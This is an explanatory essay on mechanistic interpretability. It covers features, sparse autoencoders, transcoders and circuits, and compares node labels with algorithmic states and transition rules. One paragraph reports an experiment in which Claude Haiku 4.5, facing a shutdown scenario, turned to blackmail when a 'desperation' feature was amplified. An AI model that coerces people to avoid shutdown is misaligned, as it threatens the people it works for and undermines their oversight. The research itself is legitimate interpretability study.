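# States and algorithms in neural network circuits: what interpreting the nodes explains and what it leaves out

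## Activations, weights, features and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a classroom example to many billions in the language models behind chat assistants. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. The engineers then have a system that works, but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find that explanation by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs. Researchers often present their findings as a circuit, a diagram of the parts responsible for some behaviour, with arrows between the parts and a label on each, such as "curve" or "text in Arabic".

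Many of these labels describe what a part of the network holds at some moment. How well correct labels explain the computation is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing activations from weights.

### Activations and weights

Most networks work in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one for the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. Each layer computes its new list using another set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the activations at layer 0 as a⁽⁰⁾ = x, where x is the input, and those at layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where the trained parameters determine the function f⁽ˡ⁾.

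A typical layer contains neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number, since abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first neuron has an incoming weight of 1, and the second has a weight of −1. The output adds their activations, each with a weight of 1, and all the biases are zero.

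| | Input x = 3 | Input x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the first hidden neuron | 3 | 0 |
| Activation of the second hidden neuron | 0 | 2 |
| Activation of the output | 3 | 2 |
| Weights into the hidden neurons | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Weights out of the hidden neurons | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the top three rows change with the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network with six hidden neurons to do this for three inputs at once. Training produced the same arrangement, with a "positive side" neuron, a "negative side" neuron and a sum for each input.

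More than one set of weights can produce the same outputs. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged for every input, but raises the neuron's activation at x = 3 to 6. The size of an activation therefore means little unless we know the weights around it. Elhage et al. had to choose a convention for this scaling before they could draw their networks.

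### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in wide use are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts each token off with a list of numbers called its embedding. From then on every position in the text has a running list of its own, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer amounts to two additions:

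x_mid = x_in + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

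Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions, called the attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones. It then mixes vectors from these positions according to the pattern and adds the result to the stream. One pair of weight matrices determines where the information comes from, and another pair determines which information the head copies and in what form. Many researchers call the proportions "attention weights", which is confusing because they are activations that the head computes afresh for each text.

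The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Like the absolute-value network, it consists of a matrix of weights, a nonlinear function, and a second matrix of weights. Its hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

### Features, and the search for directions

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. This worked well in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they rotated a picture that activated one of these neurons, its activation gradually faded and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

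The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make connections harder to trace. Olah and his colleagues point out that if two linked neurons have five meanings each, the link represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

So researchers also look at directions. The activations of a layer with n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a set of fixed coefficients for adding them up. In a layer of two neurons with activations 2 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is a direction with one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers take to represent one thing, but they have not settled what it must do to qualify. Joshi and colleagues define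 a feature as just a subspace of the activations, and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature's activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal bearing on it.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features on nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, which does little harm if they are seldom active together. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect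 dogs.

Small networks show the effect under controlled conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* also describes networks with 40 hidden neurons trained to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. The arrangement in the table uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were zero often enough, the trained networks had neurons that each helped compute several absolute values, and they represented more inputs than they had neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own.

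When the feature directions are unknown, researchers can search for them by training a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a list of activations h, computes a much longer list z = ReLU(W_in h + b), and approximately reconstructs h from z with a second matrix, W_out. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, so that only a few entries are nonzero on any one input. Each column of W_out is then a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z gives the strength of that feature on the input. People or automated pipelines name the features from the texts that activate them most. Different decompositions can reconstruct the activations equally well, and Barez et al. advise researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximation, not as the true features.

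An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. How the layer before produced them is outside its task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave a device of the same form a different task: from the *input* of an MLP, predict the MLP's *output*, again with few active features. This is a transcoder, and it imitates what the layer does. The gain shows when one asks how an earlier feature i affects a later feature j at the same position. The direct contribution is

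z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is the activation of feature i on the present text, d_i is the direction that feature i adds to the stream, and e_j is the direction to which feature j responds. The first factor changes from text to text. The second comes from the transcoders' weights alone and holds for every text. It is the division in the table again, now between features that people can name.

The three researchers used a similar calculation to find the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on one feature of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The highest-scoring tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish, so the researchers could guess the feature's meaning without looking at any text. The transcoder's features were also no harder to interpret than the SAE's. When the researchers rated 50 of each without knowing which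 was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

A transcoder is still a substitute for the layer. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), Chris Olah has warned that such a substitute may predict the original's output accurately but compute it differently. Some of a transcoder's features may also be less novel than they look. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the features active in late layers closely match single neurons.

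### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. For example, a probe could recover the sign of x from the two hidden activations of the absolute-value network.

The other common tests are interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measures the effect on the output. Setting the second hidden neuron's activation in the table to zero changes nothing at x = 3, but at x = −2 it reduces the output from 2 to 0. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value the same component had on a different input. Patching the second neuron's activation from the run on x = −2 into the run on x = 3 makes the hidden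 activations 3 and 2, a pair that no input produces, and the output becomes 5.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction shows whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

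### Circuits and their nodes

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. For example, each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When two connected detectors share an orientation, the positive weights between them trace out the curve. The later detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie end to end along that path, and pieces with the opposite orientation lower its activation. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set all the weights by hand and get detectors that behaved much like the originals.

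The definition has since broadened. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph whose nodes are "computational components" or "representational units" and whose edges represent the flow or transformation of information between them. In 2020 an edge was a weight, which is the same for every image, but under the newer definition it can also be an influence that researchers have measured on only one prompt.

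The word "node" now refers both to components, which perform operations, and to features, which are quantities that take a value. In the induction circuit of small transformers, the nodes are components. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. A second head uses that information to find the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score, so after A B C A B the model predicts C. The first head is usually called a "previous-token head", which describes what it does. Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features and drew graphs with those features as nodes. A label like "Polish surname" on such a node describes what a high value indicates. A neuron both performs an operation on its inputs and has a resulting value, but its label generally describes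 the value.

The gap between naming the nodes and explaining the computation is widest for features. A feature's label can be entirely correct without explaining how the network computed the value or what happens to it next, whereas a head's label is at least a first description of an operation. Barez et al. themselves call features "units of analysis rather than complete explanations".

The gap exists even in the absolute-value network. We can label its nodes "x", "size of x if positive, otherwise zero", "size of x if negative, otherwise zero" and "absolute value of x". These labels are true for every input, both in the network in the table, which adds the two hidden activations, and in a network that outputs the larger of the two, because one of the pair is always zero. We can tell the networks apart by reading their weights, or by using the patch that sets the hidden activations to 3 and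 2, which makes the first network output 5 and the second output 3. Anybody can check four weights, but a language model has billions, and a person can take in only the labels. If every node in a circuit had a correct label, what would still be unknown about the computation?

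## State, transition rule and algorithm

Labels describe what a computation holds. To find out what they leave open, we can use an exact account of computation that theorists have had since the 1930s. It separates the state of a computation at one moment from the rule that turns each state into the next.

### States

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. The tape is divided into squares, and the machine scans one at a time. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions, which Turing called m-configurations. Its current m-configuration and the symbol on the scanned square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which m-configuration it has next.

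The machine in his first example prints 0 and 1 alternately, with a blank square after each. It starts on an empty tape and scans only blank squares, so its table needs just one line for each of its four m-configurations, here lettered A to D.

| m-configuration | Operation | Next m-configuration |
|---|---|---|
| A | Print 0, move right | B |
| B | Move right | C |
| C | Print 1, move right | D |
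| D | Move right | A |

After four steps the machine is back in A, but the tape now has two figures on it and the scanned square is four places further along. Turing used the term "complete configuration" for the number of the scanned square, all the symbols on the tape and the m-configuration taken together. This machine returns to m-configuration A endlessly but never repeats a complete configuration.

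Later writers also call a complete configuration an instantaneous description, but they differ in how they use the word "state". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses it for the m-configuration. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000), the logician Yuri Gurevich reserved it for the full instantaneous description and preferred "mode" for partial conditions such as "waiting" or "active". Here, a computational state is the full description, as in Gurevich's usage, and a local state is one part of it, such as the m-configuration.

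In 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations, Turing imagined one who stops after every step and leaves a note of instructions for continuing the work. The note and the symbols on the tape together make up what he called the "state formula". A complete state is therefore everything that a person who knows the rules would need to take over a half-finished calculation. (Automata theory has a related definition, in which two histories lead to the same state if they leave the same possibilities for the future.) Turing stated the rules separately, in an axiom that relates each state formula to the one before.

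### Two ways to a greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, the largest whole number that divides both. One procedure for finding it stores a pair of numbers (a, b) and repeatedly replaces the pair with (b, a mod b), where a mod b is the remainder when a is divided by b. It stops when the second number is 0, and the first number is the answer. Another procedure repeatedly replaces the larger number with the difference between the two until they are equal.

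| Step | By remainders | By subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (48, 18) | (48, 18) |
| 1 | (18, 12) | (30, 18) |
| 2 | (12, 6) | (12, 18) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (12, 6) |
| 4 | | (6, 6) |

The pair (12, 6) occurs in both runs and is the complete state in each. The label "two numbers whose greatest common divisor is the answer" is true of this pair and of the other eight in the table. But the next pair is (6, 0) in one run and (6, 6) in the other, and nothing about (12, 6) determines which.

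Knowing only part of the state is even less informative. The first numbers in the subtraction run are 48, 30, 12, 12 and 6, so 12 is followed once by 12 and once by 6. Even somebody who knew the rule could not predict the next first number without also knowing the current second number. A node in a circuit nearly always covers only part of the state, as the first number does here.

### What an algorithm consists of

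The two procedures compute the same function, but as Gurevich remarks, "there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes." He tried to define the rest with three postulates, which cover algorithms that proceed one step at a time and do a limited amount of work in each step.

The first postulate, sequential time, gives an algorithm three parts: a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a map τ from states to states. The map is the transition rule. A run is a sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which X₀ is an initial state and every later state follows from the rule:

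Xᵢ₊₁ = τ(Xᵢ)

By convention, the algorithm has stopped when τ(X) = X. For the remainder procedure, τ(a, b) = (b, a mod b) if b is not 0, and τ(a, 0) = (a, 0). For the subtraction procedure, τ(a, b) is (a − b, b) if a is larger, (a, b − a) if b is larger, and (a, b) if they are equal.

Gurevich's abstract state postulate treats a state as a collection of objects with named functions and relations defined on them. It requires that replacing the objects with others that have the same structure makes no difference to the algorithm. Which functions and relations are named sets the level of abstraction. The remainder procedure has "mod" as one of its named functions, so finding a remainder counts as a single step, however much work it would take by hand.

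The last postulate, bounded exploration, limits how much of the state can influence a step. It requires a finite list of expressions such that the algorithm makes the same changes to any two states in which those expressions have the same values. For the remainder procedure, the list can be a, b, 0 and a mod b. A procedure that checks a graph of any size for isolated points in one step violates the postulate, even though it changes only one true-or-false value, because it must examine the whole graph.

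Gurevich counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states, the same initial states and the same transition rule. A program that sets x to 1 and then y to 2 is therefore not equivalent to one that sets y to 2 and then x to 1. He concedes that a looser standard might suit other goals.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, went further and argued that no precise standard captures what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm". Their examples include the two procedures in the table. These differ in speed, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry out only the subtraction version. But most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, and the subtraction version is closer to what Euclid wrote. The difference also disappears if we program both for a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of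 strokes, because the natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly.

Another of their variants replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, the nearest multiple of 18, the run becomes (48, 18), (18, 6), (6, 0). It shares no intermediate state with the remainder run, yet people still call it Euclid's algorithm. Blass and his colleagues conclude that the standard for calling two procedures the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Somebody running a program may care about its speed or memory use, while a mathematician using the algorithm in a proof cares about the underlying idea. A claim that a network uses "the same algorithm" as a textbook procedure is therefore incomplete without a standard for sameness.

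### Snapshots and invariants

The pair (12, 6) is a snapshot of the variables' values at one moment of one run. In 1966 Peter Naur published "Proof of Algorithms by General Snapshots". A *general* snapshot is a statement about the variables that is true whenever any run reaches a particular point in the program. Programmers now call such statements assertions or invariants. Edsger Dijkstra, quoted in Brinch Hansen's *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award* (2002), considered Naur the first to contribute to the art of reasoning about programs and thought his article got too little attention because few people saw the journal.

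Going from one run to all of them takes a proof. Manna and Waldinger (1977), in *The Logic of Computer Programming*, worked through one for a slightly different subtraction program. It holds two numbers x and y, which start as the inputs x₀ and y₀. If x is 0, it outputs y. Otherwise it replaces y with y − x if y is at least as large as x, exchanges the two numbers if it is not, and goes back to the beginning of the loop. The main invariant at that point is

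gcd(x, y) = gcd(x₀, y₀)

together with the condition that neither number is negative and they are not both 0. The proof has three parts:

- At the start x = x₀ and y = y₀, so the invariant is true.
- If it is true at the beginning of the loop, it is true again after one turn. Any number that divides x and y also divides y − x, and any number that divides x and y − x also divides their sum, which is y. Subtraction therefore leaves the common divisors unchanged, and so does an exchange.
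- If x is 0, the greatest common divisor of x and y is y, because every whole number divides 0. The output is therefore correct.

These checks cover every run, however many times the loop repeats. But they are checks of the transition rule, and the invariant can't replace them. Without them, we wouldn't know whether the invariant would hold in the next run, even if we had seen it hold in a million.

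A true invariant also does not identify the rule. A program that never changed x and y would satisfy this one. Manna and Waldinger give a less obvious example by replacing the exchange with the subtraction x − y. The new program keeps the same invariant, and whenever it stops, its output is correct. But from (3, 3) it goes to (3, 0), and then it subtracts 0 from 3 forever. So to show that a program produces the right answer, one must also prove that it stops.

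Invariants are still an important part of the explanation. Manna and Waldinger point out that a machine can generate the list of checks, but finding a suitable invariant takes a deep understanding of the program. An accurate statement of what the variables have in common may be the hardest thing to discover.

We can likewise describe a node by its value on one run, by a claim about all runs, or by a rule. The absolute-value network, which has two hidden neurons, provides examples of all three.

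| What the description gives | Remainder procedure | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| A value on one run | After two steps from (48, 18), the pair is (12, 6) | At x = −2, the second hidden activation is 2 |
| A claim about all runs | The pair always has the same greatest common divisor as the inputs | The second hidden activation is the size of x if x is negative, and otherwise zero |
| A rule | Replace (a, b) with (b, a mod b) | Add the two hidden activations to get the output |

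The rule and the initial states determine every value in every run, and so which claims about all runs are true. But different rules can make the same claims true, as the two greatest-common-divisor procedures show. A feature label such as "Polish surname" reads like a claim about all runs, although researchers may have based it on a few dozen texts.

### A complete record of the states

The distinction is harder to maintain when the states are fully known, not just labelled. Suppose we had the complete state at every step, in order, for every run on some set of inputs. We would then know much of the transition rule τ. Each state in the record has exactly one successor, so the record is a table of what τ does to those states. It would show, for example, that (12, 6) leads to (6, 0) in one procedure and to (6, 6) in the other.

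A record of a set of runs doesn't cover states that none of those runs reached. Suppose we always start the remainder procedure with a pair (a, b) in which a is larger than b. Every later pair then also has the larger number first. Now take a second procedure that does the same whenever a is at least as large as b, but otherwise stops and outputs a. The two procedures produce identical records on these runs. But if we set the pair to (12, 18) by hand, the first procedure goes through (18, 12) and (12, 6) to (6, 0) and outputs 6, while the second stops immediately and outputs 12.

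The two versions of the absolute-value network, one that outputs the sum of the activations and one that outputs the larger activation, also differ only on pairs of activations that no input produces. Whether they run the same algorithm under Gurevich's standard depends on what we include in the set of states. Their transition rules are different if the set contains every pair of non-negative numbers, but the same if it contains only the pairs that inputs can produce. Gurevich allows states that no run reaches because the larger set is often simpler to describe, but he adds that the smaller one would have served his purpose.

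Someone who only wants to know what these two small networks output can ignore the difference. Ignoring it is riskier with a language model, because any record of the model's states comes from a sample of texts. That record will miss many states that ordinary texts would produce, as well as those that occur only under an intervention.

A complete record also does not show how the algorithm carries out a single step. The step from (48, 18) to (18, 12) could use long division, repeated subtraction or a printed table of remainders. Blass and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no entries. One program starts at the top, reads an entry, follows the branch it indicates, and reaches the answer after six entries. Another reads all 63 entries and finds the answer in a list of 2⁶³ cases. Each program does all this in one step, so they have the same states and the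 same transition rule.

The three of them count these programs as the same algorithm. If the difference matters, they say, we should describe the programs at a finer level, for example by adding to the state a record of which entries the program has read. The two programs then have different transition rules. This is a good reply to the claim that a description in terms of states can never capture operations, since we can always show how a step works by dividing it into smaller steps with states between them. But each smaller step has its own rule. Turing ended the regress by choosing operations so simple that it was hard to imagine dividing them further.

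### Networks without a loop

In the informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared a network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its features to variables. He wrote that understanding a program requires understanding both its variables and the operations on them. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, but x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. Olah nevertheless thought that finding interpretable features was arguably the central task, because a person cannot make sense of the parameters without separate variables.

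The comparison needs one adjustment. The greatest-common-divisor programs apply one rule over and over, while a feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers once, applies a different function f⁽ˡ⁾ at each layer. It still fits the definition of an algorithm if we include the number of the layer in the state. The transition rule is then

τ(l, a) = (l + 1, f⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(a))

until the last layer, where the state stops changing. On the input −2, the absolute-value network passes through the states (0, −2), (1, (0, 2)) and (2, 2). Every run has the same length, so nobody has to prove that it stops.

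Invariants also work slightly differently. Because there is no loop, no invariant has to hold through repeated steps, so each layer can have its own. For the hidden layer of the absolute-value network, one possible invariant is that neither activation is negative, at least one is zero, and the first minus the second equals x. We then check that the first layer's function makes this true for every x, and that the next layer's function turns any such pair into the absolute value of x. Both checks succeed for either version of the network.

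In a transformer, the state between two layers is the residual stream at every position in the text, because later attention heads can draw on any earlier position. One feature at one position is a tiny part of this state. A single run of a transformer also gives less evidence about each rule than a run of a program with a loop. The subtraction run in the table uses its rule four times, whereas a layer's function acts on the whole state only once per run, so researchers need other inputs or interventions to see how the function treats other states.

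Researchers know more than a person who sees only a record of states, because the weights and the network's design give every f⁽ˡ⁾ exactly for all possible activations, whether or not any text produces them. They have the complete algorithm of every model they train at the level of multiplications and additions, but it is far too long for anybody to take in and has no terms for features such as surnames or curves. They lack a transition rule at the level of the features that is as short as "replace (a, b) with (b, a mod b)" and accurate enough to predict what the network does. Labelled features can provide the vocabulary for such a rule, but researchers still have to work out the rule from the weights or from experiments on the network.

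## What the label on a node tells us

Suppose a feature in a circuit diagram is correctly labelled "text in Arabic". From the label we learn what the feature responds to, but not how the network computes its value or what later parts of the network do with that value. Those two questions are about the transition rule, since they concern the steps before and after the feature.

### How features get their labels

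Researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes, describes this as the standard method. Researchers often add a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, which they find by multiplying the transformer's final matrix by the direction that the feature adds to the stream and seeing which tokens' scores go up. The list leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature, so it answers only a small part of the third question.

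Nobody can do all this by hand for a whole model. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller language models, has 458,752 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore pass the top examples to another language model, which writes a description. They then test how well a model given only the description can predict the feature's activations on other texts. This test is sensible, but it again covers only what the feature responds to, so a description can pass without including anything about how the network computes or uses the feature.

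The top examples can also give the wrong impression of what a feature responds to. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at how small language models handle relative clauses and found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But judging by the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, these features seemed to track something more specific. Both descriptions may be right, with the more specific one applying to the features' strongest activations and the singular-or-plural one to their role in this circuit.

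A plausible label does not show that the network has learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to predict social emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and his colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A neuron with random weights still responds more to some texts than to others, and the texts it responds to most may well have something in common.

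Sometimes a neuron makes more sense if we look at what it contributes instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but its output has one simple meaning. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

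### Two features for "green"

*Circuits Updates* compares two features that have nearly the same label but different effects. The researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, in one word. Two of the active features, both from the middle layers, responded to the word "green" in computer code and promoted tokens to do with green. The model still answered "Green" when the researchers suppressed Feature A, but it answered "Red" when they suppressed Feature B. Someone who had read only the labels would have concluded that both features helped to produce the answer.

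To find out why, they looked at which later features each one connects to. They measured each connection by taking its strength from the weights alone and adjusting it using statistics on how the two features are active together. Feature A fed features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. Feature B fed features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter for a different question, so the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green. When they suppressed Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

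They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar examples and promoted similar tokens, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score in the table is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last.

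| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, so the usual evidence for a label was almost useless here. The downstream features helped only a little, since a score of 0.355 in a group of five puts the right feature between second and third place. The researchers chose groups whose labels were hard to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't show how often labels mislead people in general. It does show that two features can have the same answer to the first question and different answers to the third.

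In another example, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, not just discussing it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers raised that feature's activation, but not when they raised the others.

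Single neurons can be useful in the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with directions trained for that purpose.

### Why start with the variables?

Researchers put a lot of work into naming features, even though connections matter so much. Olah makes the case for this work by comparing a network's weights to a compiled program, its features to the program's variables, and its architecture to the processor. He argues that nobody can understand a network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with their size. Programmers have the same difficulty with ordinary software and avoid it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the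 program might do.

A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. But a weight only specifies how one activation affects another, so we can't interpret it without knowing what the two activations stand for. The activations form a space with thousands of dimensions, which brings back the original difficulty unless we can divide the space into parts and understand each one separately. That is why Olah called understanding the variables "arguably" the central task. He wrote that splitting a program into modules makes it easier to read, but he called the prospect of reading one whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables "terrifying".

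By this argument, we need labels before we can read the program, but we still have to read it. Olah's own example, y = x + 5, shows how labelling and reading depend on each other. The line means little until we learn that x is the hour in London in winter and y is the hour in Karachi. But without being told, we might have worked out what y was by finding the part of the program that displays it next to the word "Karachi". In practice, researchers need rough labels before they can make sense of any connections, and then need the connections to correct the labels, as happened with Feature A.

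### Lewis Smith's objections

Smith thought the field had become too attached to the labels. In a 2024 essay he criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space and that each of these directions stands for one thing people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would completely describe the network. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, and he worked on sparse autoencoders himself. But he doubted that such directions account for everything a network computes with, so he also doubted plans to make a model safe by listing all its features.

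His first objection concerns variables internal to a computation. Researchers label a feature by finding something in the input or output that matches it. But a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything the user types in or sees. If a network had such a variable, the examples that activate it most strongly would look unrelated, and researchers might dismiss it as uninterpretable.

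Smith had no example of a counter like this in a language model. He mentioned a feature for the nth item in a list, but that counts something visible in the text. A single pass through a transformer has no loop either, so perhaps we shouldn't expect one. Every activation is also a function of the input, so some description in terms of the input always exists, though it may be hard to find. Suppose a node is active whenever the first number in the remainder procedure is 12 after two steps, and its top examples are the starting pairs (48, 18), (25, 13) and (100, 22). Most people would struggle to see what these have in common. The easiest way to find out is through the procedure, which shows that in each pair, 12 is the remainder when the first number is divided by the second.

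A direction can also be hard to label because its concept is unfamiliar to the person interpreting it. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who knows little about thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. They probably couldn't identify the concept from a few examples, even though the direction has a single, precise meaning.

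The second objection is that saying a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" is true but postpones the explanation. The feature might just detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

We can answer part of this objection without looking inside the network. Persian also uses the Arabic script, so a feature that only detects letters should respond to Persian and to random strings of Arabic letters, while a feature that depends on Arabic grammar should not. Careful testing of what a feature responds to can therefore rule out some ways of computing it. It can't always identify the right one, because two procedures may give the same value on every input, as the two greatest-common-divisor procedures do.

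Smith also worried that a catalogue can keep growing without adding understanding. A network might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with enough entries might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". All nine labels would be accurate, but they would hide that the network handles colour and shape separately. Smith compared this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name and can't see why that is not a system of numbers.

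### The regress and the chess program

Another objection is more philosophical. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand it? We could look for a smaller feature inside the first, but the same question would come up. Smith took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who made a similar point about representations in the mind. We might explain how somebody chooses a chess move by saying they picture the board in their head. But they still have to choose a move on the imagined board, which is roughly the problem we started with.

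The regress is a problem for the view that features alone explain understanding, but not for the view that features and operations explain it together, because the operations can get simpler until nothing is left to interpret. For example, a universal Turing machine can have another machine's table written on its tape, where anybody can read it. But it needs rules of its own for using that table. If those were also on the tape, it would need further rules for using them, so at some point it has to follow a rule without looking it up.

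Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit representation. In *Styles of Mental Representation* he criticised the assumption that a system can use a piece of knowledge only if some part of it stands for that knowledge ("no computation without representation"). A chess program may always move its knights correctly without containing a statement of how knights move. The remainder procedure is a simpler case, since its rule doesn't appear in any of its states. Smith suggested that, on this view, circuits may come first, and features may sometimes be just a residue of what the circuits do.

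His main example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gives the positions after A a better expected value. Some variable presumably stores the decision, and the network may represent some facts about which side is stronger. But the reason for preferring A depends on the whole search, and no single node contains it.

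This is a good example of something that labels on nodes would miss, but that the engineers who wrote the search could fully explain. They would need only the search rule and a record of the positions and their values to account for the choice of A, although they would have to take the network's evaluations as given. It is less certain how far the example applies to language models, because AlphaZero's search is a conventional program outside its neural network. Smith said that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He used the example to show that tacit computation exists, not that it is common.

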